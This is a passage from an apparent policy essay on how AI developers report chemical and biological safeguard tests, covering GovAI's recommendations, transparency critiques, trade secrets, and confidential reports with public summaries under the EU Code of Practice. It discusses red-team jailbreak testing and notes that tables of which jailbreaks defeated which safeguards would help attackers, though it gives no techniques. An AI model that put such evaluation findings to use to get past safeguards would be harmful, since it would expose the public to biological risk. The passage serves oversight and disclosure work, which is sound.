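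GovAI also recommends that developers explain how they will strengthen safeguards as a model becomes more helpful to would-be bioweapon makers within the same capability tier, and how they reassess safeguards after new findings. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's chemical and biological tests and stayed in the same tier. Under GovAI's proposal, Anthropic would also say how much more capable a model in that tier could become before it needed stronger safeguards.

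The last two recommendations would give vetted scientists wider access, with more oversight where the developer relaxes the model's restrictions. Anthropic already lets organisations apply for such access if its safeguards get in the way of their biological research.

GovAI acknowledges that most current tests cover model-level safeguards and miss other protections, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine the results for all safeguards into a single "safeguard level". This could help an executive or regulator compare products, but an engineer could not tell from it what to fix.

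### The case for publishing, and its costs

Outsiders need to see how a test was done to correct mistakes in it. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the methods and results of many biological tests were so opaque that little was known about their quality. Epoch AI accepts that some secrecy may keep dangerous information from attackers, but doubts that this fully explains the lack of detail.

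*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) supports that doubt. It compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed with 23 experts. Each report gave some useful details that the other two left out. If one company can safely publish a detail, the others should be able to explain why they can't. A common standard would also be fairer to the companies that disclose most.

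The case for secrecy is strongest when a report describes what worked. A table matching each jailbreak technique with the safeguards it defeated would help engineers and attackers equally. An attacker could use even a list of the subjects with the weakest safeguards to decide where to start. In biology, the model's successful answers may themselves be dangerous.

Trade secrets are a separate concern. Model Reports cover a model's architecture, its training methods and the developer's plans for the next six months, all of which would interest competitors. The public doesn't need most of this to judge whether a safeguard works. But developers also have commercial reasons to hide embarrassing results, and an outsider often can't tell whether information was withheld for that reason or to protect a trade secret.

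Reporting also takes time. Anthropic published three system cards in 60 days, on 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, which is longer than the gap between the last two cards, although developers can test more than one model at once. Signatories can reuse earlier assessments that still apply, and small companies may give less detail. Larger companies can skip some work if a new model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. Opus 5.5 might not qualify in cybersecurity, because it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reports.

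Some items take much more work to report than others. Preparing transcripts for publication may take weeks because someone has to remove dangerous material. Publishing how many fixes testers retested, and how many of those worked, takes very little work.

### Two versions of one report

A confidential report with a public summary is a reasonable compromise. The AI Office, which must protect confidential information under the Act, can examine the evidence, while the public learns the conclusions and the general reasons for them. This arrangement works only if someone who has seen the full report would object to a misleading summary, but no measure in the Code requires the AI Office to certify that a summary is accurate.

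Readers of the summary therefore have to trust that:

- the developer has not left out tests that went badly
- the material it removed was really dangerous or commercially sensitive
- the results apply to the configuration they use
- the AI Office has read the full report closely and would act on a problem.

External evaluators can reduce the need for trust if they are free to disagree in public. Under Measure 7.4, they keep control over publishing their findings. Measure 3.5 generally requires developers to give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and forbids retaliation against those who follow certain rules. As in coordinated disclosure, developers can delay publication only for a limited time, normally up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when the findings would materially increase the risk.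 The developer selects the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria.

A developer could go further and publish a list of every safety test it ran, marking those whose results it withheld. Readers could then see which subjects the summary omitted, and the test titles alone would rarely help an attacker. The AI Office could confirm that the list was complete by checking it against the full report, without revealing anything else.
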